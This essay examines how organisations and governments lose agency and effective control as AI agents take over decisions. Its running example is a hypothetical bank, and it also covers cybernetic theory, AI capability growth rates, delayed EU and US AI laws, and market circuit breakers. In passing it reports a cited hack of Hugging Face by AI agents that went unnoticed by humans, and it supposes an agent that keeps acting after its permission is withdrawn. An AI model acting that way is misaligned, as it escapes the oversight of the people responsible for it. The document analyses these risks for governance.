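# Loss of organisational agency and human control when AI outpaces governments and firms

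## What it means for an organisation to be in control

Organisational agency is an organisation's ability to set its own goals, revise them and reliably achieve them. Firms, ministries, hospitals and courts all have it to some degree, and all lose a little of it from time to time. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a larger loss, because AI systems now do part of the work of directing an organisation. They sort incoming information, recommend decisions and increasingly carry them out. An organisation can lose its agency even when every AI system does roughly what its makers built it to do, although public discussion of "loss of control" mostly concerns machines that escape their operators.

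A hypothetical regional bank with forty branches lends mainly to farms, shops and small builders. Its board wants to keep credit available to the region's small businesses while losing no more than 2% of the money lent each year. For decades, loan officers read the applications. Now the bank rents an AI model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, predictions or decisions. The model belongs to a frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank uses the model to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. The agents open each application, fetch the tax records, write to the applicant for missing papers, estimate the risk and draft a verdict. They grant loans below €50,000 on their own and send anything larger to a credit committee of three people, who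 meet on Thursday afternoons. The bank still answers for every loan, so this is delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system while keeping nominal responsibility for it.

The bank is invented, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists credit approval among the decisions that machine-learning models already make in real time. Whether such a bank still controls its lending depends on what counts as "the bank" and what "control" means, and both are harder to define than they seem.

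### Whether a bank can want anything

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states are agents over and above the individuals who compose them. On this view, "The bank wants to keep its losses below 2%" is more than shorthand for what a few directors want. Whether they are right affects how to explain what such bodies do and whether to hold them responsible as one would a person.

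An organisation's judgement can differ from that of most of its members, because it depends partly on the procedure for combining their views. Suppose a bank's rule is that a large loan requires both a steady income and adequate collateral, meaning property the bank can sell if the borrower stops paying. On a committee of three, one member thinks the applicant has both. The second accepts the income but finds the collateral inadequate, and the third accepts the collateral but distrusts the income. Two of the three would therefore refuse the loan. But if the committee votes on income and collateral separately and then applies the rule, each condition passes by two votes to one and the bank lends. Someone who knew only what each member thought of the loan would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

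Chin and colleagues use a less demanding notion of agency than List and Pettit. For them, a corporation can "want" something without being conscious, so long as it sets goals and acts on them. They call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever pursues them a system, and they allow the two to overlap. The bank, for example, sets the 2% target and is also most of the system that pursues it. This notion is enough for judging control, but it has an awkward consequence. If the bank's procedure helps to make its judgement, then putting AI agents into the procedure changes what is doing the judging, while the board may believe that it has only bought a faster tool.

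### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would be met anyway, such as making the sun rise. They also exclude winning the lottery, which is possible but which nobody can do reliably without cheating. They let the required degree of plausibility and reliability vary with the setting.

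They also define a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which equals yes if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* has a high chance of reaching it. An organisation is in control, without qualification, if it only ever chooses pairs for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control of a particular goal if at least one system available to it gives a yes for that goal. An organisation can have one kind of control without the other. For example, a bank might be in full control of its 2% target but have no control over whether that remains its target.

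An organisation in control meets four conditions, and the one most often forgotten is that it can keep setting and changing its goals. Goals come in layers. The bank's ideal is a region where small firms can borrow, and its strategy is the 2% limit. Below that come tactical choices, such as a new loan for young farmers, and operational ones, such as answering within three days. When a lower goal fails, the bank can often replace it and still achieve the higher one. If a drought made the 2% limit unreachable for a year unless the bank abandoned its farmers, a well-run board would raise the limit to 4% until the drought ended. But if an outside contractor has built the limit into the agents' instructions, and nobody left at the bank knows how to rewrite them, the agents will keep to 2% and the farms will fail. An organisation can also set goals too high because it overestimates its tools or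 because they have recently got worse. Chin and colleagues cite a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, that after an update in February 2026 Anthropic's model Claude took 80 times as many requests to produce worse results from the same human effort.

An organisation in control also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which it pursues a goal. All three steps can fail at the bank. Sensing fails if the agents estimate shops' income from card payments, because they will underrate every shop whose customers pay cash, and this bias will affect the same villages each time. Deciding fails if the committee keeps to last year's rule on building loans when current figures show that half the builders in the valley are in arrears. Acting fails if the committee resolves on Thursday to stop lending to a property developer, but an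 agent already released the final instalment on Monday.

The bank's loop has a deeper problem, because a bank that judges its lending by defaults reacts only after the damage has begun. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) distinguishes regulators that react to a threat from those that react only to the damage. A mouse that runs when a cat approaches reacts to the threat. A thermostat in a water bath responds to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby showed that a regulator of the thermostat's kind can never be perfect, because its information comes from the very errors it is meant to remove. It gets less information as it removes more of them, so it has to let small errors through to prevent large ones. Bad loans take a year or two to default, so a falling default rate could mean either that the agents are choosing well or that their bad loans have not yet defaulted.

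### Enough different responses

A control loop can run perfectly and still be too weak for the disturbances it faces. Ashby's law of requisite variety, an arithmetical result he derived from a game, sets the minimum strength it needs. The law is usually paraphrased to mean that an organisation needs enough different responses, available quickly enough, to match those disturbances.

Two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), look at a table. D picks a row. R sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the outcome R wanted. Now suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice, so that a given response to two different disturbances never has the same result. To hold the outcome steady R must then change column with every row, and once R has used every column a new outcome is bound to slip in. With *r* rows and *c* columns,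 the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. In logarithms, with V for the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Say that twelve kinds of trouble can strike a borrower, from hail to divorce to a customer's bankruptcy, and that the bank's old loan officers had twelve ways of dealing with them: a payment holiday, a longer term, a visit, a second guarantor and so on. At best they could bring all twelve to the one outcome the board wants, a repaid loan. The agents have three responses, which are approve, refuse and refer. Twelve divided by three is four, so at least four different outcomes will occur, however cleverly the agents choose. (In bits, 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits distinguish four outcomes.)

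No experiment or better AI model can overturn this law, because it concerns what arrangements a table allows, but a better model can change the table. Ashby gave a looser version for cases where one response works equally well against *k* different disturbances, which lowers the floor by a further log *k*. If each of the agents' three responses suited four kinds of trouble, three responses would be enough. The law therefore does not show that the bank was wrong to automate, but it is a reason to check whether the agents added responses or only sped up the common ones. Because nobody can count the troubles of a real loan book, the law is more useful for deciding what to look for than for calculating a number.

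Chin and colleagues use the payments company Klarna as their example. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, taking under two minutes for each, compared with an average of eleven for staff. Klarna said it did the work of 700 people, and cut back on hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially on unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and began to rehire. The assistant was faster at the frequent requests, and the firm had mistaken that for an ability to handle all of them. Still, Klarna noticed the problem and reversed course, as an organisation that retains its agency would. The case is therefore good evidence of lost variety but rather weak evidence of lost control.

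Speed is part of variety too. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, even if it has all the heating power it needs. For an organisation, the relevant quantity is the response lag, the time from the first visible sign of a problem to an action that affects it. Volume matters as well. A bank that routinely handles single forged applications may be overwhelmed by a thousand on the same morning, and AI has made forgeries cheap to produce.

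The last condition is that the parts of the organisation work towards roughly the same ends, though they need not share all their goals. In Chin and colleagues' running example, a delivery company has an interest in how its driver handles the parcel, where their goals overlap, but not in whether the driver is learning the guitar. This condition usually fails because the organisation rewards a bad proxy for what it wants. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts customers opened, and staff opened fake ones. The invented bank could make the same mistake by scoring its agents on how many applications they close in a day. Its agents could also work against each other, with one group, paid for by the sales department, lending freely to builders while another, working for the collections department, calls in the builders' debts, even though the board approved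 both groups' goals.

These conditions overlap. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, which can be described as a lack of variety. It can also be described as a conflict between goals, because NASA was under pressure to launch often and this had come into conflict with launching safely. Chin and colleagues accept both descriptions. The conditions are therefore a list of places to look for problems, and counting how many of them a bank fails would mean little.

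### Losing the machine, the outcome or the say

People use "loss of control" for different problems that can occur separately. A bank loses control of an AI agent if it cannot constrain or stop it, for example if the agent keeps granting loans after staff have withdrawn its permission. Most of the definitions that Chin and colleagues found in the literature describe this kind of loss.

Losing control of outcomes is different from losing control of a system. The bank loses control of outcomes when farms cannot get credit, or losses pass 2%, and it cannot fix the problem. This can happen even if every agent obeys. The bank may have given its agents a poor instruction, which they follow exactly, or fraudsters may use their own AI tools to flood it with plausible applications. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it; disruption is enough. If an agent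 goes rogue and staff catch it within hours, the bank has lost control of a system, but the outcomes people care about barely change.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. We can call the latter "effective authority", meaning the practical power to change what happens, with the information and time to use it. The bank's committee has every right to refuse a large loan. But if 300 recommendations now reach it each Thursday and it sits for four hours, it has 48 seconds per loan. According to Ashby, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, and the committee can take in little about a loan in 48 seconds. The members will approve what the agents recommend. They keep their formal authority, but the effective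 authority has moved to the agents and to whoever configures them.

On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler under the name "Tank Day", with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the offending slogan later without submitting it for approval. The chief executive lost their job. It is unclear how much AI was to blame, since an approval process this lax would also have missed a human copywriter's mistake. However, a Korean copywriter would probably have recognised the date, and the company had come to rely on that kind of knowledge without writing it down.

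An organisation also needs more than a working off-switch to be in control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which means people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. The bank's head of credit may have the switch and the right to use it, but if their bonus depends on the volume of lending, they lack independence and will not use it. The paper adds that different parties hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure to connect them. In the bank's case, the laboratory built the model, an outside auditor can test it and report concerns, and only the head of credit can turn the agents off.

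### Parliaments, frozen goals and sheep

A deadlocked parliament can have ample formal and effective authority. Its members are well informed, and the civil service would carry out any law they passed, but they cannot agree on one. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the parliament has lost control over the subject in dispute, though it may keep control over every other. This seems right, since an account of control that considered only whether orders are carried out would miss the deadlock. One difficulty is that some constitutions require large majorities precisely so that a minority can block change. The deadlock then frustrates the parliament but serves the purpose of the constitution's founders. Chin and colleagues would answer that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. That is true, but it also means we cannot say whether a country has lost control without specifying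 which body and which goal we mean.

A firm can also achieve a goal it can no longer change. Suppose the bank's agents reliably meet its 2% limit every year. The board would like to lend more boldly to new businesses, but replacing the agents would cost more than the bank earns in five years, and the loan officers who could have done the work by hand have retired. Judged by results alone, the bank would seem to be firmly in control. On the two-part formula, it controls the goal *g* but not its choice of *g*. Chin and colleagues accept that an organisation can keep control over a goal it no longer wants, and they locate the loss one level up, where the goal it cannot change now works against what the board does want. That seems correct. This case is also the most worrying, because the bank's quarterly figures would not reveal the loss.

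A shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a hill without directing any single sheep, and few would say that the shepherd is not in control. Chin and colleagues use this example, an idea they take from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, to show that control at a higher level does not require control at every lower one. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) starts from the odd fact that people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that the machine is taking control away. *Are drones out of control?* (Di Nucci, 2016) had earlier addressed the suspicion of military drones, which arises partly because there is no pilot in the aircraft. Di Nucci argued that inferring less control from more delegation relies on a flawed concept of control. The Living Library's notice of the 2020 book describes the same idea applied to democracy, where citizens hand power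 to representatives in order to govern themselves better and then feel powerless.

Chin and colleagues apply the paradox to organisations, claiming that giving up control of the details can increase control of the result. Every rule that keeps a subordinate in line also removes some of the subordinate's possible responses, so tighter alignment tends to reduce variety. For example, if a bank scripted every conversation between its loan officers and its farmers, the officers would be obedient but would make worse loans.

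This is an argument for letting the agents work, and it answers the simple objection that no human reads the small applications any more, but how far it extends is less clear. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argued in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct control is no reason in principle to fear machines, and that the hard task is to find the limits of sustainable delegation. The shepherd example suggests where some of those limits lie. If the dog drives the flock towards a cliff, the shepherd sees it within seconds and stops the dog with a whistle. The bank sees its bad loans only after two years. It may not know how to correct the agents by then, and if the loan officers are gone, it has no one else to do the work.

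### Where the definition is too wide

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions lose control, as they define it, all the time. People miss trains, companies damage goods, governments lose elections and societies suffer epidemics, all of which can happen without AI. The same definition covers gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps. Because the definition includes both a missed train and the end of human self-government, it is not enough on its own to identify which losses of control are alarming.

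This definition of control is broad partly by design. Some systems theorists argue that nobody controls a society or a public debate, and that outsiders can only perturb such systems. Chin and colleagues reply that a person who understands a system well enough to perturb it reliably towards a chosen end does control it, imperfectly but meaningfully. This reply is fair and keeps the term usable for banks and governments, but it sets the bar so low that almost everyone counts as having some control and losing some of it.

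Their remedy is to ask whether a failure dies away or spreads. This shifts the focus from control to course-correction, which means noticing that things are going wrong and changing direction in time to affect the outcome. A bank that has a dreadful year, finds out why and rewrites its lending rules has lost control in the broad sense but kept its agency.

The definition still leaves a gap. An organisation can stay in control by lowering its goals, because it sets them itself and their plausibility depends on its circumstances. Suppose that each year the bank's board drops whatever the agents cannot deliver, starting with the young farmers, then the cash-only shops, then the villages without good data. Every remaining goal is plausible, and the bank reliably achieves them all. On the bare definition, it is as much in control as ever. Seeing what it has lost requires comparing its current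 goals with those the board would have set ten years earlier, which is possible only if someone kept a record of them.

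## Response time: when AI changes faster than an organisation can react

An organisation can know what it wants, keep a record of it and still correct its course too late. How late depends on its response lag, which has four parts, because someone must notice the first sign of a problem, work out what it means, decide what to do and then do it:

*L* = detection + understanding + decision + execution

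Suppose the laboratory that supplies the regional bank's model updates it, and the agents begin to misread the tax records of farms with seasonal incomes. The first visible sign is a rise in refusals that week. The head of credit notices it three weeks later in a monthly report. Tracing it to the update takes two more weeks, the committee meets the following Thursday, and staff need another week to rewrite and test the agents' instructions. The bank's lag, counted from that first sign, is about seven weeks. Some problems have no visible sign at first, such as a bad loan that will default in two years, and the time before a sign appears adds to the total delay.

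A firm like this loses most of its time finding out what is wrong. Once the committee knows, it can decide in an afternoon, although only for its own bank. A banking regulator learns of the fault later, because it depends on banks' reports, and then has to establish whether the problem affects one bank or all of them. It can use only its statutory powers, and it usually has to consult the firms it means to bind and give them time to comply. Only a legislature can create new powers. It may hear of a problem as early as anyone, since voters and newspapers complain to it, but it tends to be the slowest of the three because it takes months or years to decide.

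A late response can be worse than none. Chin and colleagues list acting at the wrong time as one way an intervention can fail. If the bank tightened its rules for farms just as a drought ended, it would penalise them for conditions that had already passed.

### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

This worry is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can still change a technology cheaply, but they cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early 20th-century British Royal Commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

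Faster government would not escape Collingridge's dilemma, in which waiting improves understanding of a technology but makes a response harder to carry out. When cars were new, a parliament that could pass a law in a day would have passed one about the dust they raised, because their more serious effects were not yet understood. Collingridge therefore put little faith in better forecasts and advised people to prefer choices whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct.

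Gary Marchant's "pacing problem" is the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed of legal oversight. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant argued that most laws assume a technology will stay as it was when the legislature wrote them. He added that legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower, partly because each new regulation has to survive more analysis and litigation. If he is right, the gap widens both because technology keeps changing and because the institutions that regulate it are slowing down. The pacing problem is also easier to quantify than Collingridge's.

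### The arithmetic of a lag

If a quantity doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *L* months to respond, then before the response takes effect the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The usual measure for AI is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Their employer, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), had earlier calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for 2019 to 2025.

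| Lag | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (the bank's repair) | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,024-fold |

Growth during the lag is exponential, so nearly halving the doubling time nearly squares the growth factor, from 6 to 32. For the same reason, even a small reduction in the lag matters, and at the faster rate each month an institution cuts lowers the growth factor by about a sixth.

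The formula assumes that the trend will hold for 18 months, which nobody can guarantee. The 32-fold figure measures how far the technology moves during the wait, but how much that growth weakens the response depends on the rule. A seat-belt law works as well in a country with a million cars as it did when there were a thousand, but a rule that requires a human expert to check every AI-written program fails once there are 32 times as many programs to check.

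### What the time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set and runs the model on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, describes how it then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A horizon 32 times as long would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work.

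A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not that it works for 27 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

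That goes too far, because records of real work also show fast growth, although from a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A rough logistic curve through each month's two figures suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October length is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the growth since March implies a doubling about every five months, or 12-fold growth over an 18-month lag.

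Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same company's data to argue that real ability, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, is growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. The rough curve gives this weak support. The task length at 80% success barely changes between March and October, but estimating it means extrapolating well below the two-hour tasks. The 80% figure is more relevant than the 50% one to a bank that wants four in five loans handled properly, while an attacker who can try a thousand times needs much less reliability.

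Even a perfect measure of AI ability would not show how fast society is changing. The horizon doesn't measure how many banks use a model, how much they let it do or how much harm results. A board can hand an entire loan book to AI agents in one meeting, so a firm's exposure can jump while the horizon stays the same, or remain at zero for years while the horizon rises rapidly.

### Brussels postpones, Washington drafts

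The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out. The time horizon was doubling about every seven months in those years, so it grew about 35-fold before the law passed. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's draft lacked.

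The Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said firms first needed standards and guidelines, which were not ready (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Member states approved the postponement on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The first delay is 16 months, long enough for 22-fold growth at the current rate.

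The delay was partly a choice, since large American and European firms had lobbied for looser rules. But the pacing problem also played a part. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich says in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* that the original date was practically impossible to meet. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gained time. The EU amended the law in little more than seven months, although the Centre for Future Generations had expected this to be difficult. The same amendment banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, with effect from December 2026. The EU could evidently decide quickly when enough governments and firms wanted it to, but it had trouble carrying out the law because somebody still had to write the standards.

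Congress has had more trouble deciding. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The science committee cleared its share in July, but by 17 September nothing had reached the floor of the House. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The House then had only days left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Lawmakers had noticed the problem fairly quickly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several other bills, including one whose sponsors cited that summer's hack of the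 company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of an attack that AI can launch without humans noticing.

By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

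Those 18 months cover only execution. Even if Congress had passed the SAFE draft the day it appeared, most measures would have started about 24 months after the June draft. Over 24 months, the time horizon grows 11-fold at the older rate and about 100-fold at the newer one. The draft includes two powers that could offset this delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, and the government could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The second power would change *d* rather than *L*. If it increased the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, growth over 18 months would fall from 32-fold to less than 6-fold.

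Some of a legislature's delay is worth keeping because it gives committees time to question witnesses, opponents time to find errors, and firms time to prepare. A Congress that could pass any AI law in a week could pass a terrible one, and Collingridge's advice would then matter mainly for how easily the next Congress could repeal it.

### When organisations hurry

Firms and agencies that respond faster face a different risk, and the United States may have had a small example in November 2026. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports a series of outages that month. Microsoft's email and office tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on 16 November, and Apple's services and a classified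 network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down the next day.

AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the authorities had urged everyone to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA itself cited routine maintenance. Clayton's remark is the only evidence that AI indirectly caused any of the outages. Those who have explained the other outages gave different causes. Microsoft attributed its own partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The government and the companies found no link between the failures and no sign of a cyberattack.

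The mechanism is still plausible, because a published patch also helps attackers. They can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use AI to do this. If attackers need a week to turn a patch into an attack, a hospital that tests every patch for a month is exposed for about three weeks. Installing patches the same evening would avoid that exposure but might crash the hospital's own records system. Faster attackers leave less time for testing, so the hospital has to accept more of one risk or the other.

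### Five seconds in Chicago

The best evidence against the pacing problem comes from the stock market, where slow institutions have governed very fast machines for decades. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large American investment fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. The fund's program sold at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and the price plunged.

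At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices.

No official could have grasped the situation in five seconds. The joint report took almost five months, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fill. The response still came in time because the exchange had decided beforehand how to respond. With a circuit breaker of this kind, an organisation completes the slow parts of its response before an emergency, leaving only detection and execution, which a computer can do.

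The five-second stop worked because a computer could read the price instantly and nobody disputed what it was. Every trade in the contract went through one exchange, which had the power to stop them all. A stop that short did almost no harm, so the exchange could tolerate false alarms.

People still have to choose a circuit breaker's threshold well. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but these did not trigger in 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and the first threshold was 10%. About five weeks later, the SEC approved pauses for individual shares. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before it could lock them in, and the market closed early twice in four days. A badly designed breaker can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, but China's regulator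 was at least able to suspend this one overnight.

The regional bank could easily copy the idea. It could halt its agents whenever one day's approvals to builders exceeded twice the usual number, and have its staff handle those loans until the committee met, provided it still employed people who knew how. The conditions are much harder to meet for AI as a whole. There is no single measure equivalent to a price, and METR's own researchers warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anyone can run a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download, so there is no equivalent of a central exchange to shut. Stopping the agents that sort a hospital's emergency patients would disrupt care, even if it lasted only an hour. Nobody can undo the theft of a million medical records the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The SAFE draft's emergency orders are probably the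 nearest equivalent for frontier models, but a politician must still decide to issue them.

Legislatures can also decide in advance what happens if they or their agencies are late. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, wants Congress to give an expert agency firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if it misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the dumping of untreated waste on land from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. Industry therefore had good reason to want the agency to finish on time. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the obligations were postponed because the standards were late. Automatic defaults will be crude, because their drafters know least about the technology. A legislature under enough pressure can postpone them too, but it has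 to vote for the delay in public.

### Whether adoption is slow enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, adopting those products, and the slow diffusion that follows as organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they redesigned the factory around many small motors, which took around forty years. On this view, the doubling time that matters is the one for AI's use in consequential work. If that use doubled every two years, it would grow only 1.7-fold during an 18-month lag, and most institutions could keep up.

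METR's latest results give the argument some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Jobs full of such tasks will presumably take longer to hand over to AI than coding has.

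However, slow adoption protects an organisation less than it seems to, because other people's adoption affects it too. A small museum that has never bought an AI tool may well have a website written in PHP, which it had to patch because somebody else's AI had helped find security holes. Software also spreads more easily than motors do. An update to the bank's model reaches all forty branches overnight, and no building has to be redesigned. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI is far from a typical employer in this respect, but it is also one of the places where speed matters most.

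Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on comes from regulation, especially in fields such as medicine where errors can be fatal. Counting on regulation to slow adoption until regulators catch up would be circular, particularly when the EU has just postponed its rules for high-risk uses. The comparison with electricity also holds only if adoption has to wait for reorganisation. Factory owners had to reorganise first because electric motors paid off only in a new kind of factory, but the bank can install its agents this year and profit from them at once, even if it takes ten years to learn how to supervise them.

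So the objection holds against using METR's curve to judge how fast society as a whole must adapt. Most schools, courts and town halls will not have to cope with 32-fold change in 18 months. The objection is much weaker for a hospital's computer security or for the AI laboratories themselves.

### Governments with their own AI

Governments could use AI to shorten their lag. The Centre for Future Generations mentions automated threat detection as a defence AI could help build, and a regulator could have agents read every bank's loan records daily instead of waiting for quarterly reports. The gain depends on which part of the lag AI shortens. Suppose that reading and drafting take four of Congress's 24 months, while hearings, votes, elections and setting up a new agency, which depend on people persuading one another, take twenty. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents that did all the reading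 and drafting instantly would cut growth during the lag from about 100-fold to 47-fold, but the other twenty months would remain.

The people governments regulate or defend against also have AI. A lobbyist can use AI agents to write ten thousand objections to a draft rule as easily as a government agency can use them to summarise the objections. In computer security, attackers may gain more than defenders. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

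An official also has to decide whether to trust the summary. If AI reduces a three-month analysis to an afternoon, someone must either spend time checking it, which restores some of the delay, or sign it unread. A ministry that routinely did the latter would appear to respond much faster but would keep only its formal authority, like the bank's overloaded credit committee.

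## Delegation: how authority handed to AI becomes hard to take back

An official who signs an AI system's summary without reading it can still go back to reading the documents, but this gets harder each year that nobody reads them. Suppose the regional bank came to rely on its agents in five steps, and its board had a sensible reason for its choice at each one. The agents advised, the loan officers started approving that advice by default, the bank cut the officers' jobs, their skills and records decayed, and finally the bank could no longer restart the old process.

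### From advice to approval

At first the agents only advise. An officer opens an application and finds a risk estimate and a draft verdict beside it. This second opinion costs the bank almost nothing and catches mistakes that a tired officer misses, such as a tax return for the wrong year. But because officers see the estimate before they decide, the bank no longer gets a human verdict that is independent of the machine's. The bank could hide the estimate until the officer has decided, but then each application would take longer.

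Within a year or two, the bank's officers approve the AI agents' work by default. They have found that the agents are right about 98 times in 100, and rereading a hundred files to find two mistakes seems a poor use of the day when customers are waiting. The bank loses its check on the agents. It also can no longer tell how accurate they are, because it measures their errors by counting the officers' corrections, and that number falls when officers stop looking.

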